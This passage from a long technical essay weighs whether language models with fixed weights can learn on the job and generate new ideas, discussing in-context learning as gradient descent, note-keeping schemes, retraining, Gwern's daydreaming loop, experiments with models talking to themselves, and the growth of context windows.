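The two results agree because both calculations do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent first boils the examples down to a value of w and then applies it to the new input. Attention compares the new input with each example directly. For N examples, a starting weight of zero and a learning rate η, the general form is:

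$$\left(\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i\right)x = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

The left side is gradient descent and the right side is attention. The 0.1 in the example stands for η/N.

Each further layer can perform another step of gradient descent. The first layer also subtracts from each example's output the part that the first step already accounts for, which leaves 1 and 2. A second layer repeats the operation on these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5. This raises the prediction to 4.5, the same value that a second step of gradient descent would give.

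Training might not find a network that can be built by hand, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer on a stream of random problems of this kind, mostly with ten examples of ten input numbers each, and never repeated a problem. The trained weights matched the hand-built ones except for a difference in scale. On inputs outside the training range, the layer and gradient descent got worse together, which suggests that they were following the same procedure. A trained five-layer network did better than five plain steps of gradient descent because it had learned an improved version. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds a proof for the simplest case, a single layer of this type.

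A fixed-weight model can learn in the sense that training gives it a procedure for fitting a rule to examples it has never seen. The fitted rule exists only in temporary values, which disappear when the session ends.

### How far the result reaches

These networks are much simpler than a large language model. They use linear attention, which omits the softmax, the step that turns the matches into proportions adding up to one. When von Oswald and colleagues put the softmax back, the agreement with gradient descent was weaker. Their main experiments also packed each input and its output into one token, whereas ordinary text keeps them separate, though a two-layer network learned to join them first and then take one step of gradient descent. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises this work for relying on such conditions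 and derives a related equivalence for a single softmax layer. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

The theory may also understate what large models do. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) points out that most of this theory covers learning from a few labelled examples, but language models adapt to their context in many other ways, including active exploration.

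Another limit bears on the concepts premise. To fit curves as well as straight lines, the network first passes each example through fixed layers that turn it into a set of features. The gradient step then adjusts only how those features combine. Such a learner can combine its existing features in new ways, but it does not gain new ones. This fits Byrnes's view that a fixed-weight model cannot reach the ideas of a really new science. It does not prove him right, because a large model has many layers and can write down intermediate results and read them back.

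One commenter on Patel's 2025 essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site went further, arguing that a model's temporary state can express anything its weights can, and that an agent's whole working life could be one long session. His argument rests on linear attention, in which the running total of the examples acts on a new input just as a matrix of weights would. He estimated that a software engineer's career would need a context about a million times longer than a million tokens, and conceded that today's models gain little from such lengths.

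Another commenter replied that the strongest game-playing programs had learned by changing their weights, and that systems that update their weights during use seemed to do better than those that don't. The first commenter answered that this only reflects where researchers have put their effort. The mathematics supports his view of what a state could hold in principle, but it doesn't provide a way to train a model to fill that state with something as useful as what training puts into the weights.

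### Aeroplanes and birds

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made a less technical case in his reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He objects to the aim of making language models more like people. He compares AI developers, who once took inspiration from human intelligence, to the makers of flying machines, who took it from birds. Developers now have the equivalent of the Wright brothers' aircraft, he argues, and their job is to get to the Boeing 737 as fast as they can. He expects systems built on language models to learn continually, though not as humans do, just as he thinks they already reason in their own way.

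Lambert thinks human work takes a lot of context and quick thinking, and that models are starting to get both. He cites the improvement in ChatGPT's memory and how easily models infer things nobody has told them. He also takes up a question from François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. If there is no difference, a model that adapts well within a session already does what Patel says is missing. But Patel's complaint was mostly that the adaptation disappears after the session, which Chollet's question does not address.

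The aeroplane comparison shows that a machine can achieve a result in a different way from nature, but it gives no reason to think that context and notes can produce original research. Lambert was answering a claim about ordinary work, and he adds that general intelligence doesn't require replacing human workers one for one. That argument works better against Patel than against Byrnes, because a research system has to build on its own ideas somehow, though it doesn't have to improve the way a good video editor does.

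Lambert also doubts whether such learning would be welcome. Transformer quotes him as worried about a fast, personalised feedback loop between users and a company-owned AI system. He would rather the public did not have the option at all, given the companies' incentives.

### Two predictions from Anthropic

Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which reports both statements, says they led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic knew something others did not.

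By early October 2026, with less than three months left, there was little public sign that Douglas was right. Andrew Lampinen, first author of *Latent learning*, wrote in May 2026 in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that humans were still superior, although he also thought his field had spent years on the wrong problems. In August, Patel still argued that real continual learning was needed, in a Dwarkesh Podcast episode that the podcast index StationLM lists as *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Dennis and colleagues found no major platform that updates weights for individual users.

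The verdict depends partly on what "satisfying" means. If it means keeping information, OpenAI's own recall figures suggest that assistants improved in 2026. If it means that a deployed model gets more skilled through its own work, nothing public comes close. Amodei gave no date, so his statement could still prove true, but he did not publish his evidence. Both men also work for a company that benefits if people believe them.

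Patel's forecast has held up better so far. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in December 2025 that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He cited in-context learning as a precedent, since developers are still improving it years after GPT-3.

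### Failures with other causes

Greenblatt gave a different reply in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay at the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He accepted that models do not learn on the job but argued that something else limits them on most useful tasks. In software engineering, he wrote, models working alone could not match people who had three hours, typically because the models were bad at acting independently or were confused. He allowed that learning might be the limit for Patel's podcasting tasks, but thought that some ordinary further training would probably fix the problem, and that companies had not made this easy for users because they had more urgent things to improve.

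Another commenter offered an example while making a different point. He gave o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, a chapter of a Latin textbook that prepares students to read Caesar, and asked for a version that prepares them to read Pliny. The model failed to infer why the chapter repeats words at certain intervals or which words need a translation in the margin. Everything it needed was in its context, so a better memory would not obviously have helped.

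The three-hour comparison dates from 2025, and developments since then support Greenblatt. Patel acknowledged in June 2026 that models were solving more ambitious problems over longer periods, and said anyone who used them for programming knew this. Their weights still stayed fixed during use. If the lack of on-the-job learning had been the main limit in programming, better training beforehand should not have helped so much.

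Patel does not seem to have answered Greenblatt directly, but his point about tasks that nobody can rerun a thousand times serves as a reply. He was puzzled that models were improving slowly at using ordinary software, such as web browsers, even though it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop. Part of his explanation is that a developer can't send a thousand copies of a model through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but so far this takes a lot of labour. He expects the problem to shrink once models can build the imitations themselves.

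He therefore concedes that training can make up for the lack of learning on the job when the work can be rehearsed. The remaining dispute is about work that nobody can rehearse.

### Training a model to learn within a session

Those who think fixed weights are no obstacle argue that training need not cover every job if it can teach a model how to get better at an unfamiliar one. Patel describes this as the AI companies' main research bet. The companies train models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks whose results a computer can check, in thousands of settings. They hope the models will acquire general habits, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and dead ends.

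The mechanism is plausible because the reward in a long task may come only at the end, so training strengthens whatever earlier behaviour led to it. That can include testing an idea, noticing that it failed and trying another. The model would then resemble von Oswald and colleagues' small networks, in which slow training produces weights that let the network learn quickly from its context. Laskin and colleagues' algorithm distillation showed something similar for trial and error on closely related tasks.

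Defenders of this view can also answer the complaint that models learn wastefully. By Patel's figure, a model in training learns about a millionth as much from each example as a person does. But the developer does this training once for billions of sessions. Users care about how quickly the model learns within a session, and Patel agrees that this has been improving.

Patel doubts that the habits will carry over far enough. His test is whether such a model, dropped into Texas politics in 1948, could give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his Senate seat than Johnson's own judgement. He takes a hint from Amodei, who told him, when asked why models get worse with long contexts, that a company may train a model at one length and then serve it at a longer one. Patel infers that a model that is good at short tasks will not automatically be good at long ones, and that a model that is good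 at office tasks is even less likely to be good at building a company.

Amodei's remark could also mean only that a network may work badly at context lengths it has never handled, which developers could fix by training at longer ones. That would leave open whether a model that has learned to investigate one subject can investigate another.

For research, the bet looks best at grade (a), in fields where a computer can check the answer. A developer can set a model the same mathematical problem a thousand times, and a proof checker can mark every attempt. Experiments that take months are harder to use for training. For grade (c) there is hardly any training signal, because success takes years to show. A model might still acquire the ability indirectly, as people do, but nobody could reward that ability during training.

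### Context for the task, files for the project

Even a model that learned well within a session would still lose what it learned when the session ended. The usual answer is to keep this information in different stores, and *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay discussed in early 2026, describes this approach in the most detail. During a task, the model keeps everything it finds in its context, perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text. At the end, it writes short memories and longer documentation. The memories, such as the fact that a company prefers German, go into the context of every later session. The documentation goes into files that a later session opens only when it needs them.

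In a calculation with invented numbers, the essay supposes that a model has a context window of a million tokens and keeps half free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. Around then the developer releases a better model, which inherits the memories and files, compresses them and continues the work. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

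This works only if the notes are good, and the essay says they often aren't. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy would react to being told. The essay suggests training models to do this. One copy would do a task and write notes, a second would use them on another task, and the reward would depend on how well both did. Most of the second tasks would resemble the first, but about a tenth would be unrelated, so that models also learned when to ignore a note. A length penalty would keep the notes short. The proposal is a sketch that its author had not tested.

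The essay also distinguishes having the right information, which notes supply, from being more intelligent, which comes only with the next model. It argues that this is acceptable because adult humans don't become more intelligent either, though they keep learning facts and skills. But the comparison leaves out skills that can't be learned from notes, such as those a surgeon gains through experience without becoming more intelligent. The scheme gives a model no way to learn such skills between releases, which is the gap that Patel and Lee describe.

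### The developer as a slow learner

The last part of the scheme is training a new model every few months. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes today's systems as having two superhuman memories, the weights and the context window, with no pathway between them. Retraining provides a slow pathway, because what people and models write this year can enter the training text of next year's model.

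How far retraining counts as continual learning depends on whether the learner is a single model or the developer together with its series of models. A single model stops learning when its training ends. The series comes closer to continual learning, because training on old and new data together adds new material while keeping old abilities. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that the series differs from a continually learning model only in speed. If the gap between releases shrank from 50 days to an hour, the series would behave like a single model that gathered experience in a short-term store and regularly moved it into its weights. *AI 2027* describes much the same process, with weekly and then daily training.

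Besides speed, another practical difference is that a person consolidates her own experience, while a developer chooses a model's training data from everything available. Notes that a model writes inside a company are usually private. In the 50-day example, the successor receives them as text, and nothing in the scheme trains them into its weights. So a laboratory's lessons may pass from model to model for years without entering any model's weights.

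Published work, by contrast, can enter the training data of later models. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, discussing the upkeep of Gwern.net, recommends working in public for this reason. He says that anyone who puts documentation where developers collect training text is "doing true continual learning", because each new generation of models will know more of it from the start. The delay is considerable, however. He noted that Claude Opus 4.6 knew about material up to May 2025, nearly a year before his comment, so he still had to supply anything newer in its context.

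Cost also limits retraining. In the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the reader who proposed a retraining cycle to Byrnes conceded that training from scratch is getting more expensive, though mixing old data into further training avoids some of that cost.

Developers also have reasons to prefer separate releases even if they could update weights continuously. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, warns that many methods for testing and aligning models assume a single, unchanging base model. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after its release. Shared weights are also cheaper to run, because one computer can serve many users at once. Patel estimates in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode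 that an individual with a personal version of the weights could get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. Fixed weights are therefore partly a choice, so their continued use in products is weak evidence about what is technically possible.

The series of releases weakens the practical conclusion that AI systems cannot contribute a sequence of new ideas, and Byrnes's argument does not cover such a series. But the series does not show that a fixed-weight model can accumulate concepts, because some of the accumulation comes from changes to the weights.

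The pace might still be slow. If each concept had to be trained into the weights before a model could build the next one on it, and this took about a year, a chain of ten concepts would take about ten years. But human research programmes can be slow too, and any concept that a model could use well straight from its notes would not have to wait for a new release.

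## Whether a model could find new ideas by talking to itself

The essay in which Gwern compares language models to amnesiacs gives a second explanation for their lack of breakthroughs. People keep thinking when nobody has asked them anything, while a model computes only when prompted and stops once it has answered. If this is what models are missing, changing their weights every night would not supply it, but a program that keeps a fixed-weight model thinking between tasks could.

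### Thoughts that arrive uninvited

Gwern's evidence is mostly everyday experience. People suddenly think of a pun, a clever reply hours too late, a worry about the stove or, perhaps once in a lifetime, a brilliant idea, often while doing something unrelated. He thought of the idea for the essay while writing about the aesthetics of video games. He connects such thoughts with the default mode network, a set of brain regions that becomes active when a person is not concentrating on anything in particular. His own stop during intense work and surge when he takes a break.

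He infers that the brain is always trying out combinations of stored items, and that only the rare interesting result reaches consciousness. The combined items are often so loosely related that the brain could hardly have picked them out in advance, so it must be trying a great many. This is a guess, and he admits he doesn't know where or how the thinking happens. His proposal for language models doesn't depend on this guess, since a program can run such a search whether or not brains do.

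### The daydreaming loop

The proposal is a short program built around an ordinary model:

1. The program draws two notes at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. It gives both to the model and asks for a connection that is not obvious, such as a shared mechanism, an analogy or a contradiction.
3. A second prompt has a model act as critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
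4. If the scores are high enough, the program adds the result to the store as a new note.
5. The program draws another pair.

The loop relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, just as a pun is easier to laugh at than to make up. The store can be a database, so the loop doesn't require changing the model's weights, although Gwern also suggests training on the results.

Storing the results lets the model build on them later. Suppose the store holds three findings from the first section: language models show the reversal curse, rats that explored a maze when they weren't hungry could later find food in it, and hippocampal damage can impair this kind of learning. From the first two, the model might notice that both concern things learned before they were needed, and that rats make better use of such learning than models do. If the program stores that observation and later draws it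 together with the third finding, the model could suggest that language models need something like a hippocampus. *Latent learning* makes a similar argument, which was developed without such a loop.

The program therefore never has to test three notes at once. This saves much work, because 10,000 notes form about 167 billion triples, over 3,000 times the number of pairs. Each stored result can also be paired with everything already stored, so the supply of untested pairs keeps growing. Old pairs may be worth retesting too, since a model that has learned something since the first test could rate them as more interesting.

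This works only if at least one of the three pairs looks interesting by itself. Gwern thinks combinations without such a pair are probably too rare to matter. That is plausible for connections of grade (b) but less convincing for grade (c), because the parts of a new theory can look pointless until most of them are in place.

He expects almost all combinations to be useless, which makes the loop expensive. From the human example, he roughly estimates an overhead of at most 20 to 1, though he doesn't show how he got that figure. He adds that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he expects AI companies to run such loops themselves and train smaller, cheaper models on the results. The loop would then supply material for the retraining described in the previous section.

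### Ten thousand notes

A worked example shows where the difficulty lies. All its inputs are assumptions. Suppose the store holds 10,000 notes and the program tries every pair once:

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000$$

If the model and the critic together used 2,000 tokens on each pair, the whole search would use about 100 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, it would cost about $500,000, which a large company could easily afford.

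Now suppose that 500 of the pairs, or one in 100,000, contain a valuable idea. The critic passes 90% of the valuable ideas and only 1% of the others:

$$500 \times 0.9 = 450 \qquad 49{,}994{,}500 \times 0.01 \approx 500{,}000$$

So about half a million ideas pass, and only 450 of them, or about one in 1,100, are good. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 21 years of full-time work to read them all.

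A critic that spots good ideas more often would barely help. Even if it passed all 500 good ideas, the output would still be 99.9% bad. The rate at which it passes bad ideas matters far more. If that fell from 1% to 0.001%, only about 500 bad ideas would get through, and nearly half the output would be good. Adding a second critic with the original error rates would instead cut the bad ideas to about 5,000, and a third would cut them to about 50, but only if the critics' mistakes were independent. Language models trained on similar text are likely to pass the same plausible but bad ideas.

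Bad ideas also make the next round worse. If the program stored everything that passed, the store would grow to about 510,000 notes, 98% of them bad. Only about one random pair in 2,400 would then consist of two sound notes. Gwern recognises part of this problem, calling the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and asking whether outside judges should review results before the program saves them.

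The result depends heavily on how common valuable pairs are, which nobody knows. If one pair in 1,000 were valuable, about one in 12 of the ideas that passed would be good, which a person could usefully sort through. But if valuable pairs are as rare as Gwern expects, the loop needs a verifier that almost never accepts a bad idea. A proof checker comes close to this when checking whether a proof is correct, though it doesn't check whether the theorem is interesting. A model's rating of a hypothesis is a much weaker filter.

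### The objection that talking adds no information

A model talking to itself receives nothing from outside, so it may seem unable to find out anything new. A theorem called the data processing inequality appears to support this. Let X be an unknown fact about the world, D the data that a model learned from, and Z whatever the model later works out from D alone. Then:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. However long the model works on D, the result cannot contain more information about X than D does. Drawing notes at random does not remove this limit. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that randomness inside a system adds information about X only if it is connected with X.

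The theorem shows that a model cannot learn facts by talking to itself if its training data have no bearing on them. For example, if nothing in the training text helps to predict whether a compound is poisonous, someone has to test the compound.

However, the inequality treats everything that follows from the data as already known, even if nobody has worked it out. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in this sense being told that they are 89 and 97 adds no information, although most readers would learn something from it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard theories of information miss this because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. The paper's example is AlphaZero, which plays better than any person. The rules of its games and its training method are simple to describe, so the standard theories imply that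 it learned almost nothing.

Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power would simulate every cell, but a limited one does better to learn about the shapes that form and move across the grid, which are not specified in the rules. In this sense computation can create information, though epiplexity does not measure whether the structure will be useful for any particular purpose.

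*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that self-improvement is not near, but accepts that more computation can make more of a fixed body of information accessible.

Mathematics is the clearest case in which working out the consequences of what is already known is enough to produce new ideas. Theorems follow from axioms, so a mathematician can make a major discovery without new data about the world. The information objection therefore does not rule out a model doing original mathematics by talking to itself. The model still has to find the proof, and something has to check it. AlphaZero had a comparable check, because the rules of the game determine who has won, and it also updated its weights as it played.

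In the empirical sciences, a model can do part of the research by talking to itself. Two published findings may together imply a third that nobody has noticed, and finding it would be research of grade (b). But if the findings only suggest a hypothesis, the model cannot confirm it without an experiment. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion* separates closed systems, which only recycle what a model already contains, from those kept open by outside signals such as experiments or independent verifiers. Gwern's loop remains closed if the critic is the same model with a different prompt. Such a critic can help sort ideas using what the model already knows, but it has no separate access to the facts.

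### A prototype

In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Sean Goedecke describes a version of the loop that he had been trying to build for some time before Gwern's essay. He used several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had trouble at almost every step.

Getting random notes was harder than he expected. When he repeatedly asked a model for a concrete fact, it gave the same small set, so he asked for twenty facts about one discipline after another and pasted the answers into a file. The connections were also vague. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might propose touch screens that use the networked nature of fungi, without any explanation of what that would mean in practice. He tried filling the context with poetry, prose and facts to imitate a wandering mind, but the models answered as if the added text weren't there. He suspects that training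 them as assistants made them ignore anything that looks irrelevant.

The system worked better when he restricted the notes to mechanisms and gave it a specific problem to solve. He chose a problem he knew well, because he had often been unable to tell whether ideas about unfamiliar subjects were any good, and he could then easily recognize good ideas. The prototype produced a few that he had not thought of and that seemed promising, and he would pay for a tool about 30% better.

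This is encouraging but informal. Goedecke doesn't report how many ideas he read to find the good ones, and an idea that is new to him may not be new to the field. His changes also made the prototype less like Gwern's proposal, because a system that works on a chosen problem no longer thinks without direction. Gwern suspects that the most valuable connections are the ones nobody would know to ask for.

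### What happens when models keep talking

Letting a model run on gives poor results. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each started from one sentence, such as the opening of a story about a baker who counts his loaves, and continued for 4,500 tokens. The main model usually got stuck within a few hundred tokens. One run repeated "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens, and another turned into the answer key for an English exam.

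Ono Filho then tried various ways of keeping the text alive. Another model, Claude Opus 5, scored short passages from 0 to 10 for surprise, for connecting distant parts of the text, and for coherence. These are the averages over ten opening sentences:

| What the program did | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Made recently used tokens less likely | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
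| The same, and changed the subject every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| The same, but inserted the model's own earlier text instead of a new subject | 1.51 | 1.39 | 3.68 |
| Changed the subject every 300 tokens and removed all earlier text except the opening sentence | 3.75 | 3.30 | 6.87 |

The subject changes were stock phrases such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," which the program inserted as if the model had written them. They had the largest effect, but some of it came from repeated text. The program rotated through four phrases, and when one recurred, the model often copied what it had written after that phrase the last time. The judge was given only the preceding 600 tokens, so it could score an old passage as surprising and new. Without the copied passages, the gain in connection from changing the subject every 150 tokens fell from 2.37 points to 0.71, while the gain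 in surprise fell only from 1.42 to 1.19.

The effect also wore off. When the program changed the subject only every 900 tokens, surprise fell from 3.18 shortly after a change to 2.00 about 750 tokens later, not far above the score without any changes. Whole documents read like a series of fresh starts, and none developed into anything larger. Ono Filho also tried a task where success could be measured, finding rules for packing items into as few boxes as possible. Changing the subject produced three to four times as many distinct working rules, but the best rule was no better.

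This supports the random draw in Gwern's loop, since new material from outside the conversation kept the text varied. It doesn't support the idea that results build up. Removing the earlier text did not lower the scores, and in a more elaborate version, a judge looking for promising passages reviewed 80 and passed none. But this was not a close test of storage, because the program mostly kept everything instead of selecting good ideas. The models were also fairly small, and surprise in a story is very different from a useful scientific idea.

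Models trained as assistants behave differently, though they also settle into habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of the same model talked, their replies moved towards a region typical of that model, whatever the topic and even when they had no sides to defend. When two different models talked, their replies became more similar, but some models shifted more than others. Claude Haiku pulled its partners towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Pairing different models therefore doesn't guarantee a varied conversation.

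Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic before comparing replies, so their measure captures style and approach more than subject matter. Two debates could sound alike and still contain different ideas. This caveat applies less to a more extreme case they recount from Anthropic's tests in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the models moved from philosophy to mutual thanks and finally to exchanges of symbols with very little vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) also reports that many conversations became repetitive, but it limited each reply to 50 tokens, which may have contributed.

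The best sign of progress over a longer run comes from *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025). Szeider told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted, gave them a memory that lasted between cycles, and ran each one three times for ten cycles. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project and worked on it. In four it experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophized about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. All the GPT-5 and o3 runs became projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 runs became philosophy.

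In one run, o3 began by reviewing what it knew about algorithms that imitate ants. Ants mark good routes with a scent, and the algorithms reinforce promising solutions in a similar way. By the middle of the run, o3 had proposed a "negative" scent to mark bad routes. It then wrote out the mathematics, connected the idea to reinforcement learning, drafted a program and found four bugs by reading through the code, which it had no way to run. Later steps built on earlier ones through written notes, while the model's weights stayed fixed. But only the model called the idea new, and marking bad routes is a natural enough step that someone may have taken it before. The run was also short, at ten cycles.

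So conversations with no outside input tend to become repetitive, while a model that has chosen a project and keeps notes can make progress for at least a few cycles. None of these experiments shows the quality of ideas continuing to rise over a long undirected run.

### Many ideas from one model

A program can ask the same question many times in fresh sessions instead of holding one long conversation. This avoids the repetition that comes from a model reading its own output, but the answers still begin to overlap. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that as Qwen3-8B, a small model, produced more answers, a shrinking share of them were new. The decline was considerably slower when the model thought in a randomly chosen language each time, out of about 100. The number of different ideas a model produces therefore depends partly on how it is asked.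 Goedecke's trouble with random facts looks like the same problem of overlapping answers.

People seem to run out of new ideas more slowly than models do. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites an experiment in which each additional AI essay added fewer new ideas to a collection than each additional human essay, and the gap widened as the collection grew. A fair comparison for research is harder to set up, because human essays come from many people and AI essays may come from a single model. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of ideas for new products, also found that using AI reduced diversity. It suggests remedies that include pooling ideas from several models and combining problems that people have identified with solutions from AI. Like Goedecke's remedy, the second has a person supply the problem.

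Variety is easy to increase if quality doesn't matter, so other systems add a stage that selects the better ideas. *ReMIND* (2026) has one model give a sober answer, another "dream" with its randomness turned up, a judge pick out what is worth keeping, and a last stage turn it into a coherent idea. In Google's system, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), some agents propose hypotheses for a scientist's goal, others review them, and one runs a tournament in which models debate which of two hypotheses is better. Another agent then improves the hypotheses.

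The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. Under the usual formula, a hypothesis rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons out of eleven. *Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (2025) rates successive rounds of hypotheses in a similar way, using a language model to compare them to the abstracts of real papers.

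Rising ratings in such a system show that the judge prefers the later hypotheses, but not that these are more likely to be true. The agents may learn to write what the judge likes, and a tournament produces a winner even if every hypothesis in it is wrong. Comparing ideas is still useful for deciding which to test first, especially if experts add their own reviews, as Co-Scientist allows.

### Training on dreams

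In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) make the strongest claim for recombination. They argue that consolidation is mainly a way of making discoveries, and that its value comes from joining material from different fields. They tested this with two systems: DREAMS, which changes a model's weights, and Sapience, which changes only a store of notes.

DREAMS trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with and without extra material that linked different fields. With a large adapter, the extra material raised accuracy on the paper's own test questions by 5.64 percentage points, and accuracy rose in all five repetitions. Randomly shuffling the links reduced the gain to 1.74 points, which suggests that their content mattered. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the gain was 14.5 points.

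The result is fragile, however. Smaller adapters showed no clear effect, and neither did two models with about 70 billion weights. With large adapters, one other small model improved a little, another got worse and a third showed no consistent change. The original model's gain disappeared when it was trained for twice as long. Part of the gain came from the model getting stuck in loops less often, and without that effect the gain was between 3.4 and 4 points. The large adapters did worse overall on GSM8K than the smaller ones, so some of the 14.5 points may be recovered losses.

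The bigger problem is that the tests did not measure discovery. Zahn and colleagues say that their "robustness" questions, where the gain was largest, test transfer between fields. The example they print is a request for help with the message "hi", and the model passed by greeting the user and offering to help. A model may get better at such questions without producing any new ideas.

They also put 20 links between fields into the context of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its accuracy fell by 9.2 points. They conclude that the benefit comes from changing the weights, not from seeing the material. This would be important evidence for the accumulation premise if the comparison were sound, but it changed the model as well as the method, and links between fields may distract a model that is answering ordinary questions. They found no clear effect when they repeated the test with another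 large model, Kimi-K2.6.

Sapience is closer to Gwern's loop. It stores scientific findings as separate claims, gives a model batches of claims from different fields, prompts it to find mechanisms they share, and stores the answers as new claims. One link it might find is between drugs that change how a protein binds and materials that change state suddenly, since both involve a threshold. Batching keeps the cost down. Running ten pairs of fields, five times each, cost about $7 in total.

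Judging the links proved harder than producing them. The judging model accepted nearly all of them under every condition, so Zahn and colleagues withdrew their original accuracy figure. In a corrected comparison with a very small sample, links from all five true pairs of fields passed, compared with at most one of five scrambled pairs. In another test, the judging model classified 46.7% of real links as genuine, but also 44.0% of links between supposedly unrelated topics. Zahn and colleagues decided that those topics shared too much background. When they repeated the test with fields as far apart as medieval history and the dynamics of galaxies, the rate for unrelated topics fell to 8.9%.

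They treat the lower figure as a success, but the earlier one may matter more in practice, because most searches would involve fields that share some background, where the judge could hardly distinguish real links from merely plausible ones. Even the lower error rate would be far too high for a large search. In the example with 10,000 notes, a critic that passed 46.7% of good ideas and 8.9% of bad ones would let through about 230 good ideas and 4.4 million bad ones.

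Their evidence from the history of science has a different weakness. They took 37 known discoveries that linked two fields and measured how similar the linked ideas were. The 35 they could evaluate all ranked near the very top of a large set of pairs drawn from 50,000 papers. But the model had probably read about these discoveries during training, and it is easier to see that two ideas belong together once someone has joined them. Zahn, of the company Sapience Labs, and his co-authors acknowledge the problem and propose a better test: give the system only findings published before a certain date, then check whether the links it proposes turn up in later papers more often than links chosen by similarity alone. For the test to be fair, the model's training data would also have to end before that date.

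## How much experience a context window and written notes can carry

Patel raised the possibility that the six months a new employee needs to become useful could fit into a context window. Six months is about 125 working days, so a model that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day would accumulate 12.5 million tokens. The assumed daily figure may be low, because one customer in Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens* reports that Claude Code can use more than 100,000 tokens just searching logs, databases and source code.

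### Window sizes since 2023

GPT-4 could read 8,192 tokens when OpenAI released it in early 2023. AI Central's newsletter article *The Context Window* traces the early growth of context windows, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the sizes for the latest models.

| Model | Released | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | early 2023 | 8,192 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | late 2023 | 128,000 |
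| Claude 3 | early 2024 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1 million, later 2 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 1 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1.05 million |

The largest context window grew more than a hundredfold in about a year and has hardly grown since. Other developers mostly caught up with Google in 2025 and 2026, but Anthropic still gave Claude Opus 4.5 only 200,000 tokens in November 2025. Google had promised 2 million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the finished model stayed at 1 million, according to FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026). The advertised window also has to hold the model's output. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000.

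Some developers claim much larger windows. Meta advertises a 10-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, but AI Central's *The million token models* mentions independent tests in which the model's recall got worse beyond 1 million. In May 2026 a Miami start-up called Subquadratic announced a 12-million-token window, which would hold nearly all of the six months. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026) covers the company's next model, from December. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reported an even larger claim from another company in the same week.

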